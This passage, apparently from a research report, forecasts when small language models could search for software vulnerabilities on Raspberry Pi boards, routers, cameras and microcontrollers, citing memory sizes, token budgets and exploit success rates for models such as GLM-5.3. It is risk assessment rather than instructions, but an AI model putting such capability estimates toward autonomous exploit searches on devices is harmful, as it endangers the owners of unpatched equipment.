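Test scores also depend on how much text a model may process. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A Raspberry Pi 5 running a 3-billion-parameter model would need one to two days per attempt, assuming the same mix of reading and writing as in the earlier worked example. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for its simulated attacks, which would take the same board five to ten weeks.

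### Whether the easy flaws will be gone

By the time a small model reaches the level of today's Qwen 3.8, stronger models will have searched the same software for years. They will probably have found many of the flaws that the small model could find, and developers will have fixed some of them. A small model that matches today's Qwen 3.8 in 2030 might therefore find far fewer flaws than Qwen 3.8 finds now.

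It is unclear whether software runs out of flaws in this way. Lbath and colleagues cite one older study that found no clear decline in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. They see no sign so far in the 2026 records that old flaws are running out. Developers also keep writing new code that contains new mistakes.

The effect would be weakest on the devices that most need it. A fix for a router's software does nothing for a router that never receives updates, and maintainers have yet to fix most of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Even organisations with security staff are slow. According to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. A small model searching old firmware in 2030 might still find plenty of flaws, though many would already be in public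 records and need no search.

### What special training and tools could change

Developers can train a small model for a specific task instead of waiting for general-purpose models to shrink. Cisco's specially trained 350-million-parameter model outscored far larger general-purpose models at choosing files, so the extrapolation is already too pessimistic for that stage. But the model's false alarms remain a problem, and nobody has shown that training alone can enable a model that small to complete the remaining stages of a search.

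Large models have improved in the same way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the model's developer, Z.ai, as saying that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts in Anthropic's comparison, against 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's parameter count had limited it less than its scores suggested. A much smaller model has less unused capacity, so further training may stop helping sooner.

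Shrinking a good large model is less promising. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual methods, such as removing parameters or training a small model to imitate a large one, mostly produced models with a lower density than the originals.

Tools can make up for some of what a small model lacks. An agent can read a file to find out what a function does instead of relying on memory, and it can use an ordinary scanner for the first pass. Some of the facts could stay in slower storage, as in the esp32-ai project.

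Tools add to the advantage single-board computers have over routers, because a router has hardly any room for the tools or the files they would search.

### Forecasts for each kind of device

No expert appears to have published a dated forecast of AI systems finding vulnerabilities on a router, a camera or a single-board computer. The nearest forecast is for desktop computers. In the 2026 AI Engineer talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. That card could hold a model with about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, with some room for text. The prediction therefore implies that the number of parameters needed will halve about four times in 18 months, or once every 4.6 months, which is close to the rate in the densing law. It is one enthusiast's estimate of general ability, and he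 gave no method that others could check.

The ranges below therefore depend on the three halving rates in the table. They apply to a device that does everything itself, and use Qwen 3.8's current ability as the standard.

The largest single-board computers may already be able to search a small program for vulnerabilities. Qwen 3.8 takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so a 16 GB Raspberry Pi 5 could hold it with about 2.5 GB left for everything else. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, it could write at most 1.3 tokens a second on that board. Reading 1 million tokens and writing 100,000 would take a little over two days at best, and the kernel-sized job would take at least seven months. Nobody has reported such a search, but memory and time no longer rule it out for small programs, and someone could demonstrate one in 2027.

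On a board with 8 GB, a 3-billion-parameter model would reach the same level between late 2027 and early 2030. A large search would then take weeks instead of months. For a board with 1 GiB, the range is late 2028 to early 2033, and compiling and running anything but small programs on it would be difficult.

By this arithmetic, a model that can recognise flaws would fit on a typical router or camera with 128 MiB of memory between 2029 and early 2035. The device would still have room for only a few dozen lines of code at a time and couldn't compile most targets, so it is unlikely to complete a search unaided even if the fastest rate of decline holds.

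The forecast of late 2028 to early 2033 for the smallest single-board computers also applies to new routers with 1 GB of memory. Such routers would be a minority for some years after that, particularly if memory stays expensive. Cameras will probably take longer than routers, because they need much of their memory for video.

**Microcontrollers.** The table's range of 2031 to 2041 shouldn't count as a forecast, because it depends on nearly 15 halvings in a row. Even at the densing law's own rate, its data cover fewer than half that many. A model with 1 million parameters could store at most half a megabyte of facts, and a chip with 1 MB of memory would have little room left for code and no practical way to test what it found. A chip with 32 MB could hold a model of about 50 million parameters, which is still smaller than any model shown to find flaws in real software. Unless someone finds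 a very different method, microcontrollers will be able to take part in the search for vulnerabilities only by sending the work to another machine.
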